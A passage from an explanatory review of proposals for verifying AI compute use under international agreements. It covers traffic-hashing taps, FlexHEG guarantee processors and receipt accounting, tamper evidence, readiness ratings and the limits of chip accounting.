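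*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on all traffic entering or leaving a data center. It is meant to work for sites with 100,000 chips or more. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, and the company can confirm that the tap sends nothing else. This kind of tap doesn't detect a hidden workload while it runs, but it makes the results harder to get out unnoticed.

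Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a complete scheme around such taps. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and invites experts to point out mistakes. The scheme proceeds as follows:

1. A tap hashes all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both the company and the verifier.
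2. The company keeps the traffic itself, recalculates the hashes, and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The company must enter the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own facility.
4. Computers that belong to each side separately re-run the declared work and check whether it complies with the rules. A result leaves the room only if the two sides' computers agree.

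The hashes work much like a completeness counter, because the company commits to the traffic before it knows which parts the verifier will ask for. If the company can't produce the matching data, it fails the check. Neither side has to trust a chip the other supplied. They only need to inspect simple analog parts together, such as the glass fibers in the splitter. The scheme assumes that the servers have no other route to the outside, so guards, cameras and sensors are needed to detect one.

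Baker and colleagues also want trusted clusters to do the re-computation, but theirs could be outside the company's premises. The verifier would provide and secure the computers, and the company would control what information leaves the building. The clusters could be small because they would re-run only random samples.

Cankaya doubts that totals alone are enough. An approved model may use as many chip-hours helping with a forbidden cyberattack as it would on a permitted task. The accounts would then balance, and only the content would reveal the violation. The scheme therefore captures enough data to identify every run of a model. This is a much more intrusive goal than counting chip-hours, and Cankaya asks readers whether the scheme attempts too much.

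Any of these checks can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or the checking software misjudging an unusual case. The checks won't deter cheating if companies can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate. The same approach applies to a gap in the accounting, such as 300,000 missing chip-hours.

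### The FlexHEG guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would place the accounting next to the chip. A small, openly documented guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favor, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip's internals.

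To count the computing behind a model, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result that it passes on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that the verifier could trace these receipts back to the random starting weights and add them up. The receipts have to record where each operation took place, or the verifier would count shared work more than once. Suppose chip A does 100 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. Each of them does 10 more units, and chip D combines their results with another 5:

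```
adding running totals:        (100 + 10) + (100 + 10) + 5 = 225
counting each step once:       100 + 10 + 10 + 5          = 125
```

The first sum counts chip A's work twice. This error might make an honest developer appear to exceed a legal limit on training, or make a dishonest one appear to have accounted for more chip time than it actually has.

Current chips have some of the parts needed for this accounting. Nvidia's H100 contains counters that track operations and data traffic. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for accounting against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them and their designers meant them for debugging.

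Manufacturers could build a guarantee processor into new chips, or data center owners could add one to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a promising place for it, since the card already handles the traffic between servers. They estimate that chips with a built-in processor would displace older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

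### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

The original proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), described an enclosure that would erase all secrets and permanently disable the chip if anyone tried to open it. Petrie and Aarne now think that an inspector who only wants to verify past work needs less physical protection, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Disabling the chip is necessary only if the hardware has to prevent future violations, because a company could otherwise break the enclosure and openly ignore the rule.

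Ansari reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid costs will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing protections can deal with many of these. Well-funded groups may attack selected chips physically. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore recommends the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find.

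Random inspection works well with this approach, and even an enclosure that a state can open is useful if the state can't close it again without leaving a mark. If someone had altered 417 of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example and each alteration had left a visible trace, an inspector who examined 100 chips at random would have about a 1.4 percent chance of missing all the altered ones.

This reasoning doesn't cover a flaw built into every chip at the factory, which Ansari regards as the more serious threat from states. An altered chip would then look like all the others. Petrie and Aarne also warn that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. If that cost is low, tampering with thousands of chips might be practical.

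### How close these methods are to use

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms in April 2026 on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The ratings most relevant to accounting are these:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
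| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial TEEs, requires R&D to resist states |
| Attestation of workloads in TEEs | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and some of that literature was already out of date. For example, Ansari criticizes TEEs for not supporting multiple GPUs, although Nvidia's newer chips have since added that support. But the overall pattern is plausible. The methods that already work mostly suit a government supervising companies on its own territory, and the methods that rival states would need are the least mature.

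Kimpson's current sensor works on one GPU. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that uses detailed power measurements. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstration unit that would cost less than $5,000 and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the full FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, and think that states could eventually combine several independent methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Cankaya believes that the proposed taps could use off-the-shelf parts, and wants a system that takes weeks or months to install. Ansari estimates that the hardware a treaty would need will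 take six to eight years or more. The two timelines are compatible because Cankaya avoids new chips, while Ansari's figure includes the time to design new chips and replace old ones.

A more fundamental objection is that accounting covers only chips the inspector knows about. Ansari cites the scholar Milton Mueller's view that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computing everywhere. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but if the method keeps improving, a large training run might no longer need a large data center.

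Baker and colleagues raise a related problem for known data centers. Developers need less computing each year to reach the same level of ability, so the same 300,000 unexplained chip-hours will produce a more capable model in the future. Baker and colleagues therefore think that sensors and taps, with their wide margins of error, are best suited to the early years of an agreement.
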